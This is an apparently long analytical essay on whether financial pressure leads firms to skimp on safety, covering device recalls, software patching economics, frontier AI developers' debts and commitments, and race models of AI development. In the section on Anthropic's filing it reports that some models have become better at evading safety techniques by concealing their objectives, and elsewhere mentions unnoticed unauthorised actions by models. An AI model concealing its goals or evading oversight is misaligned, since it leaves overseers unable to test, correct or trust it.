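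Hardware could explain a good part of the 5.9 odds ratio, but probably not all of it. If public companies made every device with hardware in it, such devices would be about half of their products and none of the private companies' products. At the recall rates Ren and colleagues found, that would give public companies an odds ratio of about 3.5. Higher sales could account for some or all of the remaining difference.

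Older product lines could also contribute. Lee and colleagues separated devices cleared before 2020 from later ones, but a device from 2005 has had far more time to be recalled than one from 2019. A new version of an old product can also inherit a fault and need a recall soon after clearance, even if nobody rushed the new version. Any device that the FDA cleared in 2024 could appear among the recalls only if it was recalled within a year, so the rapid growth in AI devices raises the share of recalls that come early.

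Public companies may also be better at reporting faults. A large manufacturer has staff to investigate complaints and file recalls. A small software company may send out a correction without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues could not count such corrections. Company size and product range also seem to influence recall decisions. Medical Xpress (2018) describes research by Mukherjee and Sinha that linked both to over- or underreacting in those decisions.

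Public ownership is a poor measure of financial pressure. *Financing Decisions and Product Introductions of Private and Publicly Traded Firms* found that, when national coverage approvals created new opportunities, public companies raised more outside money than private ones and then introduced more products. Being listed on a stock market may therefore make a company less short of cash. Private companies also have impatient investors, and a start-up running out of money has a stronger reason to hurry than a large manufacturer with many other products to sell.

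### How much missing tests matter

Ren and colleagues provide a second estimate of the risk from missing tests, though they did not look at who owned the companies. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those for which public documents didn't show whether there was one.

The difference shrank when the researchers accounted for hardware, specialty, reported problems and other characteristics. For a typical device with hardware and no reported problems, their model predicted a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if there had been a clinical study and 4.9% if there had not. Devices with missing information about a study had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher, so the paper's conclusion that their risk was higher is less certain than it sounds.

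By comparing devices with similar reported problems, Ren and colleagues may also have underestimated the harm from not testing. If a company skips a test, misses a fault and later receives complaints about it, those complaints are part of how the missing test leads to a recall.

Many of the clinical studies were also weak. Windecker and colleagues reviewed the same 903 devices, 505 of which had a clinical study. Only 12 of those had a randomised trial, and 41 had another prospective study, meaning one that collected new data. Another 193 had studies that used existing data, and the public summaries for the remaining 259 didn't give the study design. If thorough trials prevent recalls and cursory studies don't, grouping them together would make testing look less useful than it is.

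In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, the number of patients in clinical trials was the most useful predictor. But the tool used the data that Lee and colleagues had compiled, so this result is not independent confirmation. Missing tests probably make recalls more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### After the company knows of a fault

Device companies usually decide when to announce a recall. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, the office that audits US agencies for Congress, counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96% of cases. The FDA has not ordered a recall since 1992.

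This allows long delays. According to ProPublica, Philips received thousands of complaints about breathing machines for sleep apnoea and similar conditions before it started a recall, and did not notify the FDA of them. GAO says the FDA received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with such a machine between 2021 and its removal from the market in 2024, though a report doesn't prove that the machine caused the death.

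*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby et al., 2023) examined 2,144 recalls by 50 public device companies from 2002 to 2015. Companies were slower to recall devices when their chief executives owned more of the shares, especially when the fault was severe. A 2% increase in the percentage of shares the chief executive owned was associated with a 26-day delay, according to a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news release.

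The delays seem to have hurt shareholders, since waiting another three weeks nearly doubled the average stock market penalty. But the study covered only faults that ended in a recall. Suppose an immediate recall costs shareholders $10 million and a later one costs $20 million. Waiting still saves them money on average if more than half of the faults would never lead to a recall. Executives with large holdings may therefore be taking a gamble that makes sense for shareholders but endangers patients. They may also differ from other executives in ways that the study's matching methods missed, such as having founded the company.

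Stock options create a different incentive from shares. An option to buy a share at $100 is worth $40 at expiry if the share price is $140, but nothing if the price is $100 or $60. Like the owners of a heavily indebted firm, an executive with options benefits from good outcomes and avoids part of the loss from bad ones. Research on food, drink and device companies, summarised by NC State, examined how often product safety problems followed this kind of pay. The Center for Effective Government's *New Research Finds Excessive Stock Option Compensation Leads CEOs to Ignore Product Safety Problems* reports that companies that used options most widely were more likely to have recalls. This finding concerns the number of recalls, not their speed as in the result on share ownership.

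Managers can also hold back a recall for reasons that have little to do with investors. In *The decision to recall*, Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) ran an experiment with 167 managers at a large device company and repeated it with 614 people recruited online. Participants were less likely to recall a device if a doctor could spot the defect before using the device, and more likely if they understood the defect's cause. In a further experiment with 372 people, how easily a doctor could spot the defect affected decisions partly through how much participants expected a recall to cost, but more through how much harm they expected to patients.

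Ball wrote in The Conversation that the managers had not realised they were relying on doctors in this way. He also found that managers who scored higher on a short test of reflectiveness issued recalls less often, perhaps because they kept waiting for more data. AI developers could hesitate in a similar way, as they often can't explain why a model misbehaves.

Investors may do little to discourage these delays. *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry* (Thirumalai and Sinha, 2011) found no significant stock market penalty for device recalls overall between 2002 and 2005. This is consistent with the later finding on delays if most recalls are minor or prompt, and shareholders lose much only when a recall is both slow and severe.

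They also found more recalls among companies that focused on research and sold a wider range of products. In their draft, Kini and colleagues found the opposite for research spending across many industries, perhaps because research in the device industry more often leads to unfamiliar products. Companies with previous recalls were less likely to have another, which suggests that they learned from the earlier ones.

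A recall can still harm a company in ways that the immediate share price doesn't reflect. Ball, Macher and Stern found that a device company's own recalls delayed its later products, while rivals responded by releasing modest improvements sooner. After patients died and Guidant recalled several of its implanted defibrillators in 2005, it took six years to submit its next new model to the FDA. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession. A company that expects these setbacks has a reason to test more before launch, but also to keep quiet about a fault it missed.

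### Whether investors cause the missing tests

A device company may skip a clinical study simply because the law allows it. A study costs money and delays sales, and it adds little revenue if hospitals will buy the device anyway. A company with patient investors and no debt might make the same choice. To show that investor pressure affects the choice, researchers would need to compare similar devices from companies under different amounts of pressure, or follow the same companies before and after they went public.

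Nobody has yet done this for AI-enabled devices, so recalls of these devices are only weak evidence that investor pressure leads to unsafe launches. They are somewhat better evidence that companies that skip clinical tests miss faults, whatever their reason. The best evidence that owners' financial interests affect safety in this industry concerns how long companies wait to recall a device once they know it is faulty.

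## Software: releasing early and repairing later

A company that recalls a car or a pacemaker has to pay for every unit it repairs. A software company can fix a fault with one update, called a patch, and send it to a million users for little more than it costs to send it to ten.

Finding faults can also be cheaper after launch, because customers do part of the work. Many programs send crash reports automatically. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) notes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was getting 2.5 million of them a day. A company's own testers often can't reproduce a customer's error, because it depends on what else is on the customer's computer. Microsoft said in 2002 that error reports had helped it eliminate more than half of the errors in its Office XP programs.

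### Choosing when to release

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that decides when to release a program and how much to spend on patching it afterwards. Testing for longer removes more bugs but delays sales. The cost of patching doesn't depend on how many customers the firm has.

Suppose a program has 800 bugs when it is first complete enough to sell, and each month of testing halves the number left. (August and Niculescu similarly assume that testing finds bugs at a rate proportional to the number left.) Every month of delay costs the firm $3 million in sales. If the firm never issues a patch, each bug left at release costs it $40,000 in refunds, support and lost customers. A patching team would cost $2 million and prevent three quarters of that loss.

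| Months of testing | Bugs at release | Lost sales ($ million) | Total cost without patching ($ million) | Total cost with patching ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0 | 32 | 10 |
| 1 | 400 | 3 | 19 | 9 |
| 2 | 200 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| 4 | 50 | 12 | 14 | 14.5 |

Without patching, the firm does best to test for three months and release the program with 100 bugs, but with patching it does best to release after one month with 400. The bugs themselves cost the firm $4 million either way. If that figure reflects the harm to customers, patching has made them no safer, and the firm has used the whole benefit to launch two months sooner.

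A software firm with a large market has more reason to release early and repair later, because patching costs the same however many customers it has. With a quarter as many customers, the firm in this example would see lost sales and the cost of bugs fall to a quarter, but its patching team would still cost $2 million. The best plan with patching would then cost $3.75 million and the best plan without it $3.25 million, so the firm would go back to three months of testing.

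Market size doesn't have this effect on physical goods, because the cost of repairs grows with the number sold. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* compares a software monopolist with a physical-goods monopolist that has similar costs. The software monopolist releases its product with more bugs but spends more on support afterwards.

The table leaves out the cost of writing the program, which is sunk by the time the firm chooses a release date. But a firm with a loan payment due next month might hurry more, because early sales are worth more to it than the $3 million.

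### Why a monopolist may wait too long

Surprisingly, a software monopolist in the model releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A likely reason is that many customers value a program at more than its price, and the firm ignores what they lose by waiting.

If customers lose $2 million of this extra value for each month of delay, delay costs society $5 million a month. With patching, releasing at once would cost society $10 million and testing for a month would cost $11 million. Society would be better off with an immediate release, but the monopolist waits a month.

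A rival can remove that delay. If waiting would also lose the firm $2 million a month in sales to a competitor, waiting costs it $5 million a month in total, and it releases at once. In the 2003 version of the model, which includes two competing firms, the firm with the more valuable product always launches earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but it invests more in patching.

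This conclusion depends on who suffers from the bugs. Suppose criminals use them to take over customers' computers and attack other people. If the firm releases at once, those people lose $16 million even with patching, and each month of testing halves that loss. Society's total cost is then lowest after two months of testing, at $18 million. The monopolist still releases after one month, and the firm with a rival still doesn't test at all. Competition therefore makes things worse when outsiders bear much of the harm, although it helped when customers bore it.

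*Patching the Cloud* extends this kind of model to software that the vendor runs on its own computers, which is how most customers use frontier AI models. In the model, such a vendor does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. This is true even though the vendor that runs the software bears more of the cost of defects.

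### How rivals and publicity affect the speed of repair

Researchers can more easily measure how long a firm takes to patch a security flaw than how much longer it could have tested the program.

The same flaw often affects several companies' products, for example because they all use the same free code. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of companies. Companies patched faster when direct rivals or companies in unrelated markets had the same flaw. Companies in unrelated markets matter because the first patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against anyone who hasn't patched.

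An earlier version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), estimated that companies released a patch about 24 days sooner because of the threat of disclosure and 52 days sooner because of competition. It also found that a company with 10% higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner. That fits the theory, since a patch costs the same to write regardless of sales but protects more revenue when sales are higher.

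In browsers, competition seems to have the opposite effect. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) studied 586 browser flaws from 2007 to 2016, which took 100 days to patch on average. With one fewer competitor, companies released a patch about five days sooner. This benefit was weaker for a dominant browser. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found the same pattern in data from 2009 to 2018.

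Jo's explanation is that browsers are free, so companies compete on quality for users whose attention they can sell to advertisers. In the 2017 model, each of n equal firms invests in security in proportion to

√((n − 1) / n²)

This is 0.50 for two firms, 0.43 for four and 0.33 for eight, because each firm wins fewer users from a given improvement when it has more rivals. It is zero for a monopolist, because security costs money and users cannot switch to another firm.

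The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Internet Explorer accounted for 441 of the 586 flaws. The number of competing browsers varied only between four and eight, and much else in the industry changed along with it. A simple time trend can't fully account for those other changes.

The two sets of results may also be compatible. When several companies' products share a flaw, customers can compare how quickly each company fixes it. Jo counted all the browsers on the market, and their flaws mostly differed, which made a slow company harder to spot. As with English hospitals, competition may help most where customers can compare quality.

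Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the company privately and set a date for publishing it. Google's Project Zero, for example, allows 90 days. In Jo's 2017 data, companies patched flaws about 50 days sooner when disclosure came within the usual period. But Project Zero also publishes a flaw once the patch is out, so a quick patch can cause early disclosure. This probably accounts for some of the 50 days. The 24-day estimate is more convincing because a company has little control over when somebody else patches a shared flaw.

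### What deadlines do to quality

A company that plans an early launch must give its programmers earlier deadlines. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity but lower quality under time pressure. Researchers most often detected an effect during quality assurance, when staff test and check the software.

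These studies are good evidence that rushing harms quality, but they don't show how often pressure to recover capital causes the rush. Deadlines can also come from a customer's contract or a manager's optimism.

Software quality also depends on how a company organises its work. August and Niculescu cite 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code for companies with improvised methods and 1.05 for those with the most rigorous ones. A company with rigorous methods could therefore test less before release and still sell a better product than one with improvised methods.

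### More flaws to patch in 2026

Repairing later works best if attackers don't find the flaws first. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly catalogued flaws that year by 13 November 2026. Another tally had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. Only 442 of the year's entries were credited to the AI developer Anthropic, which runs its own large search programme.

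Like recall counts, these figures include only faults that somebody has found. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, the numbers have grown partly because more organisations can now add entries to the catalogue.

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. The total number of flaws has doubled, so a stable share means about twice as many exploited flaws. Google's researchers, who use a much narrower count, also found an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*.

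The same researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch repaired, and attack users who haven't installed it. Publishing a repair can therefore increase the danger to anyone who is slow to update.

Many users are slow to install patches. *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study, tracked updates to ten programs on computers around the world. By the time attack code appeared for a flaw, the median share of vulnerable computers with the patch was at most 14%. *Your Patch Window Is Now Your Attack Window* reports that organisations now take a median of 43 days to fix a flaw, while widespread attacks can start within hours of the flaw becoming public. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that because security teams have so many patches to install, they need to know which flaws attackers are using and which systems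 are exposed, as well as how severe each flaw is.

AI has made flaws easier to find, but somebody still has to write each patch, check that it breaks nothing else and install it. A company that released its software in 2024 with 400 bugs, expecting to fix them gradually, may have much less time than it planned.

### When repair comes too late

In the earlier example, patches prevented three quarters of the loss. If the harm came so quickly that they prevented only a tenth, the best plan with patching would cost $14.6 million, compared with $13 million without it. The firm would then give up on patching and test for three months, but only because it pays for the harm. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's network, a later patch may stop the next attack but would not help patients already hurt, and the developer may never pay for their injuries.

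Developers of hosted AI models can change a model on their own computers without waiting for users to update, or switch customers back to an older model while they look for a better repair. This makes repair after release more practical than it is for most software, and so makes early release more tempting.

A developer loses this control if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, or if someone steals them. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own equipment, and the developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one. People who ignore a patch for ordinary software are mostly careless or busy and put themselves at risk, whereas the people most determined to keep an unsafe model may be those who want to misuse it.

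Repair also depends on someone noticing the fault. A crash is obvious, and the program can report it automatically, but customers may never learn of an AI model's unauthorised actions. Even a known problem may be harder to fix cleanly than an ordinary bug. A programmer can often trace a bug to a few lines of code, whereas a model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and retraining the model to stop one behaviour may change others.

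Releasing to a small group first can limit the damage from bugs. August and Niculescu point out that a bug is likely to cost less if the company finds it soon after launch, when few people use the product. A limited release lets the developer get reports from real users while exposing fewer people to bugs, but it offers little protection against a fault that could cause a disaster with only one user.

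Finally, the firm has to be willing and able to pay for repairs. A firm in financial distress may cut its patching team, especially if customers have already paid in full. Customers who pay by subscription have more influence, because they can leave if the firm doesn't make the repairs.

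## How much capital frontier AI developers must earn back, and how fast

In the studies of recalls and airlines, quality suffered most when firms owed large sums soon and had little money to spare. Frontier AI developers' financial positions differ widely, depending on who pays for their chips. Some belong to companies with large profits from other businesses. Others are independent and rely on shareholders and long contracts, and their suppliers may have borrowed heavily.

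### Developers inside cash-rich companies

Google, which belongs to Alphabet, and Meta both train AI models and pay for them largely with profits from advertising. Amazon and Microsoft develop models too, and also rent computing to other developers. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) gives the four companies' plans for capital expenditure in 2026:

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
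|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |

Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, though some of it will pay for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. In 2025 they spent about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...* (2026).

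Even these companies are straining to pay for their AI spending. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on new assets than their businesses bring in and must cover the difference with savings or borrowing. Meta raised $30 billion from a single bond sale in October 2025.

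Companies this profitable can borrow heavily without coming close to default, and they can respond to a bad year by building less. But their ability to cut back is limited because the four and Oracle, another cloud company, have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years.

A parent company that can easily pay its debts can still lose patience with a division. GM, for example, was solvent when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. The managers of an AI division may therefore hurry to show results even when the parent is rich.

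### Anthropic's revenue and obligations

Anthropic has no such parent. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which required it to publish its accounts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) report the latest results, and the research site Sacra compares revenue with computing costs.

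| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| Revenue per dollar of computing and infrastructure | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Renting at short notice costs much more than computing under multi-year contracts. It made up about half of the company's $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure, so the problem that quarter was a shortage of chips rather than unused capacity.

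Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. But $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Over the same nine months, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra.

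On 2 November Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, at $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. The dates in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) show roughly when the money falls due:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $71 billion |
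| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic is under little financial pressure for now. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owes under these commitments in the first year. Its customers were paying it at a rate of $68 billion a year. In November, investors bought another $81 billion of its shares (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), though the prospectus allowed existing holders to sell some of those shares and keep the proceeds.

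Anthropic's heaviest obligations fall between late 2027 and the end of 2030. Its revenue would have to rise about 70% above the third-quarter rate to match them, before paying staff. That target is not demanding for a company that grew 47% in one quarter, but Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and its total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

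Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. This means it commits to spending it could still afford if demand turned out worse than in about nine out of ten of its forecasts. That is fairly cautious if the forecasts are sound, but nobody has much experience forecasting demand for a product like this.

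### When a contract works like a debt

Most of the $900.9 billion is for computing that Anthropic has promised to buy or rent in future years, not for repaying borrowed money. Under some of the contracts, it must pay a minimum even if it doesn't need the capacity. A fixed payment like this affects a firm's owners in much the same way as a loan repayment.

In the earlier example, the owners of a firm worth $100 million refused to pay for safety tests when the firm owed lenders $60 million. Suppose the firm instead has no loan but has signed a contract to pay $60 million for computing. If it can neither use nor resell the computing, its owners are in the same position as before and skip the tests. If it can resell the computing for $40 million, it loses only $20 million on the contract, and the owners run the tests.

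The important figure is the gap between what a developer owes for its computing capacity and what that capacity is worth. The gap is small while chips are scarce. An accident at one developer might not widen it much, because rivals could take over the chips. An industry-wide slump would widen it considerably, because many developers would be trying to shed capacity at once.

How much a developer owes also depends on whether it can leave its contracts early. The investor's site inter.capital describes a deal in which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. The deal is worth up to $45 billion, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could limit its remaining payments to about $3.75 billion.

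Anthropic's customers have even more freedom to leave. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the next three months. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

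A missed payment could also make other payments due years early, while the company is short of cash. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports Anthropic's warning that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others, speed up its debt repayments and endanger its access to computing.

Some suppliers have reasons to be lenient about payment. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. As a shareholder, Amazon would lose money if Anthropic failed, so it might accept late payment. Google's interests are more mixed, because Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud but also competes with Google for customers.

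### Debts that suppliers carry

Often another company borrows the money to buy the chips. The trade publication Forkast describes $71 billion of debt that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged to finance chips for Anthropic. The borrower is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold certain assets. It buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, so the debt doesn't appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. The $900.9 billion probably already includes the lease payments, so adding the $71 billion to it would be double counting.

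The chip company Broadcom has promised to cover some of the loss on about $30 billion of the safest debt if the chips turn out to be worth less than expected. This may weaken the discipline lenders usually impose, because investors who can rely on Broadcom have little reason to ask how carefully Anthropic tests its models. Broadcom has more reason to ask, but what it would lose under the guarantee depends mainly on the resale price of chips, which might hardly change if one developer's model caused an accident.

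OpenAI loses far more on its operations than Anthropic. One of its main suppliers has also borrowed heavily. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI loses about $44 billion a year, which it must cover from savings, new investors or loans. By the end of November, its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion and had barely changed in two months, Fortune reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

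The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November 2026. Oracle had to borrow to build the data centres, and sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. During 2025, the credit-rating agencies S&P and Moody's rated Oracle two steps above junk, the level at which many investors stop buying a company's bonds, and both warned that they might downgrade it.

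Oracle's debts matter to OpenAI because an indebted supplier needs its customers to pay on time. Amazon could probably wait a year for a struggling customer to recover, but a supplier with its own bonds to repay might have to insist on payment or give the capacity to another customer. OpenAI doesn't owe Oracle's debts, so they alone don't give its owners a reason to skip safety tests.

### What two more weeks of testing would cost

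When the sums are this large, any delay can look ruinous. Suppose a developer borrows $50 billion at 8% interest to buy a computing cluster, and writes off the cost in equal monthly amounts over the cluster's expected life.

| Expected life | Write-off per month | Interest per month | Total per month | Total for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | $0.83 billion | $0.33 billion | $1.17 billion | $0.54 billion |
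| Three years | $1.39 billion | $0.33 billion | $1.72 billion | $0.79 billion |

As in the earlier two-week example, the cluster costs the same whether or not the developer delays a release for two more weeks of testing. While the chips keep serving older models, the delay costs only the extra profit the new model would have earned, plus the cost of the tests. A manager with this table might mistakenly include the cluster and tell the safety team that the delay will cost more than half a billion dollars.

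Suppose the cluster earns $1.5 billion a month with the current model and would earn $1.8 billion with the new one, before subtracting the cost of the cluster. The developer gives up $300 million a month by waiting, or about $140 million over two weeks. That is about a quarter of the estimate based on the five-year write-off, and it wouldn't change if the accountants wrote the chips off over three years instead.

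The delay can become much more expensive if a competitor launches during the two weeks. If the competitor takes customers worth $20 million a month, who stay away for two years, the developer loses another $480 million. The delay then costs about $620 million, which is more than one would estimate from the five-year write-off.

A developer that has no use for its chips during a delay may be able to rent them out. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1, a 220,000-chip data centre that its competitor xAI built in Memphis. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-notice rentals also suggest that, at least in 2026, owners of spare computing could rent it out at a good price.

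Chip scarcity makes safety tests more expensive, because they use computing that could otherwise serve paying customers. This added cost rises and falls with the market price of computing.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and competition

US companies that sell shares must list the risks to their business. They do so partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so a warning shows that a company has thought of a risk but doesn't show how likely the company thinks that risk is.

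Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the most capable models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also warned that AI systems may work faster than human reviewers can follow.

Testing may also become harder. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models now write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Some models have become better at evading safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended as a result.

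In November Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Rijo notes that crossing the threshold could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic's safety work could therefore take more time just as its computing bills approach their peak.

The company also describes pressure from competitors. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Amodei has said that Anthropic could lose customers to rivals if it has too little computing capacity, but that it could be unable to pay for the capacity if it buys too much.

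In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as evidence of a race. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. A month later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, so the company will accept some delay on its own.

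Anthropic's unusual structure limits what impatient shareholders can do. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Ordinary investors would still struggle to force an early launch, but the structure does not reduce what Anthropic owes its suppliers.

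### Which pressures apply to which developers

| Developer | Pressure from debt and fixed payments | What could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | Weak | A decision to cut the AI division's budget |
| Anthropic | Weak until late 2027, then possibly strong | Slower growth, or one default that triggers others |
| OpenAI | Already significant | Investors who stop providing money, or a supplier that can't wait for payment |

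Limited liability probably has little effect on how these companies deal with ordinary faults. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so even a $50 billion loss would fall almost entirely on its owners. Alphabet's and Meta's owners would also bear nearly all of such a loss. Limited liability would matter in a catastrophe that cost more than the company is worth. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover such a catastrophe. If share prices collapsed, owners could ignore a wider range of accidents.

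Heavy use of the chips matters mainly if it overloads the people who test the models.

Competition and the rewards of launching early affect all of these developers, however much they owe, and all of them can fix a hosted model cheaply after release. But a delay hurts Anthropic and OpenAI more than it hurts Google, which can rely on advertising revenue while it finishes its tests. Large fixed payments make delays more harmful, since a developer that loses customers to a faster rival must still pay for the computing it reserved to serve them.

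OpenAI looks the most exposed to a cash shortage. It needs outside money to cover its losses, and investors may be less willing to provide it after a late launch, but also after a dangerous one. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra while it was losing billions of dollars a quarter. If its finances lead it to hurry, the effect should be strongest in the months before it raises money or owes a large payment for computing.

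## What models and experiments say about racing AI developers

A developer under no pressure to recover capital could still rush if it expected a large reward for finishing first. Economists and AI researchers have studied such races with mathematical models in which each developer makes its best choice given what its rivals do. These models can show whether a race alone is enough to make developers careless, but not how careless real companies become.

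### How a careless team can beat a better one

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

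Suppose one team has a skill of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9, while another has a skill of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.5. The second team is less skilled but wins, because its skill minus its safety level is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the first team. It then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose that skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, that nobody knows any team's skill, and that each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, however many rivals it has, but its chance of causing a disaster if it wins rises by one point. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the cut adds half a point to a team's overall chance of causing a disaster. This cancels the gain, and neither team benefits from cutting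 safety. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the same cut adds only a fifth of a point. Winning becomes less valuable as projects become more dangerous, so the five teams stop cutting when safety reaches 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when the teams know more:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
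| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

Information about skill increases the danger in this model because a team that knows it is weak will take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams usually increase the danger too, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters far more than safety for winning. With skill ranging from 0 to 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

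### Three developers and a shared risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three AI developers. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer puts 5% of its computing into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. More capability research shortens the race, but less than proportionally, because each developer's computing doubles every six months regardless of that choice. Cutting capability research from 50% of computing to 25% lengthens the race from 18 months to about 22.

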